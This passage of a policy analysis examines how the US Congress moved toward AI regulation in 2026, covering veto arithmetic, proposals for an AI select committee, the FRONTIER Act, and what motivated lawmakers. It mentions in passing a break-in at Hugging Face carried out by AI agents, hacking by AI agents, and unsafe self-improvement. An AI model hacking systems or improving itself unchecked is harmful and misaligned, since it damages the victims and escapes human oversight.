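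The new majority still has to deal with a president who dislikes regulation. To override a veto, supporters of a bill need 67 senators and 290 members of the House if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat agreed, they would need 11 more votes in the Senate and up to 31 more in the House. Some Republicans are sympathetic, but Democrats have not agreed on whether federal rules should override state laws or which committee should write them.

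Senator Ruben Gallego asked for a Senate select committee on AI the day after Coxon resigned, and Luján followed on 24 September. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes one committee on automated AI research for both chambers. The think tank calls the threat "time-sensitive", the clearest example in the table of timing given as a reason for a measure.

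By 20 November Senate Democrats were debating how to regulate AI quickly in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). But Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel to protect their own jurisdictions, so a committee meant to respond to an urgent threat could fail because of a turf dispute. On 1 December Senate Democrats kept Chuck Schumer as leader over Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee. Schumer had not taken a position on the idea.

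House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. One of its leaders, Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, asked witnesses about automated AI research in June 2025.

### What moved Congress?

Rivalry with China best explains the racing measures. It can't explain the turn towards restraint in 2026, because members had worried about China since the first AI hearings and Johnson used the rivalry as a reason not to regulate.

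The incidents explain the timing better. Luján wrote that they made it clear "this is no longer a theoretical concern", according to MeriTalk's *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. He also wrote that AI was accelerating faster than Congress could respond, but warned that not every prediction would prove correct. He therefore based his case on the incidents and the pace of AI rather than on a predicted date.

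Several other bills respond to events like those in July. Ted Lieu's bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and one from Hawley and Chris Murphy would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue those responsible. Both would be worth considering even if AI never became more capable than it is now.

The effect of models' growing skill at hacking is hard to separate from that of the incidents, since the break-in demonstrated that skill. But the White House had asked companies for early access to new models in June, before the break-in, so official concern about what models could do was already growing. Other measures have different causes. Senator Mark Warner's proposed fund for retraining workers, for example, responds to fears about jobs, and those fears don't depend on general AI.

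Public opinion gave members another reason to act. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". Sanders launched his bill six weeks before the elections and told Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, that candidates "have got to start talking about it now". He may well have both feared superintelligence and thought the issue would win votes.

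In Rob Wiblin's account, the expectation of general AI soon motivates people to prepare policy proposals, but it takes events to persuade everyone else to consider them. Wiblin, who presents a podcast that campaigns for action on AI risks, expects general AI soon himself. He thinks companies could fully automate AI research as early as 2027, and that this makes the next two years unusually important. Even so, he believes the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to win support in Congress. He guesses that overcoming a veto will take another shock at least as large, and advises people to draft good laws before it comes.

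The FRONTIER Act is some evidence that expectations also change what bills contain. The version Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026 required incident reports, independent audits and safety assessments, and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In November his co-author, Lori Trahan, was reworking it to expand incident reporting, override only weaker state laws, and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps build new models with little human involvement.

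The break-in is an obvious reason to expand incident reporting, but it does little to explain the rules on AI that builds AI, because the agents at Hugging Face were not building better versions of themselves. Coxon's warning, the companies' statements and METR's November report on Anthropic explain those rules much better. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework also requires companies to report unsafe self-improvement, and Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of it until safeguards are in place.

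Anthropic already measures how much AI speeds up its research, so these lawmakers may be reacting more to that trend than to a predicted date for general AI. A member can support audits of that work without believing that general AI will arrive in 2027. The Pentagon committee's report is due on 31 January 2027, a few weeks after the new Congress meets. If members start citing its forecasts to explain their bills, that will be better evidence that expected dates are shaping the law.
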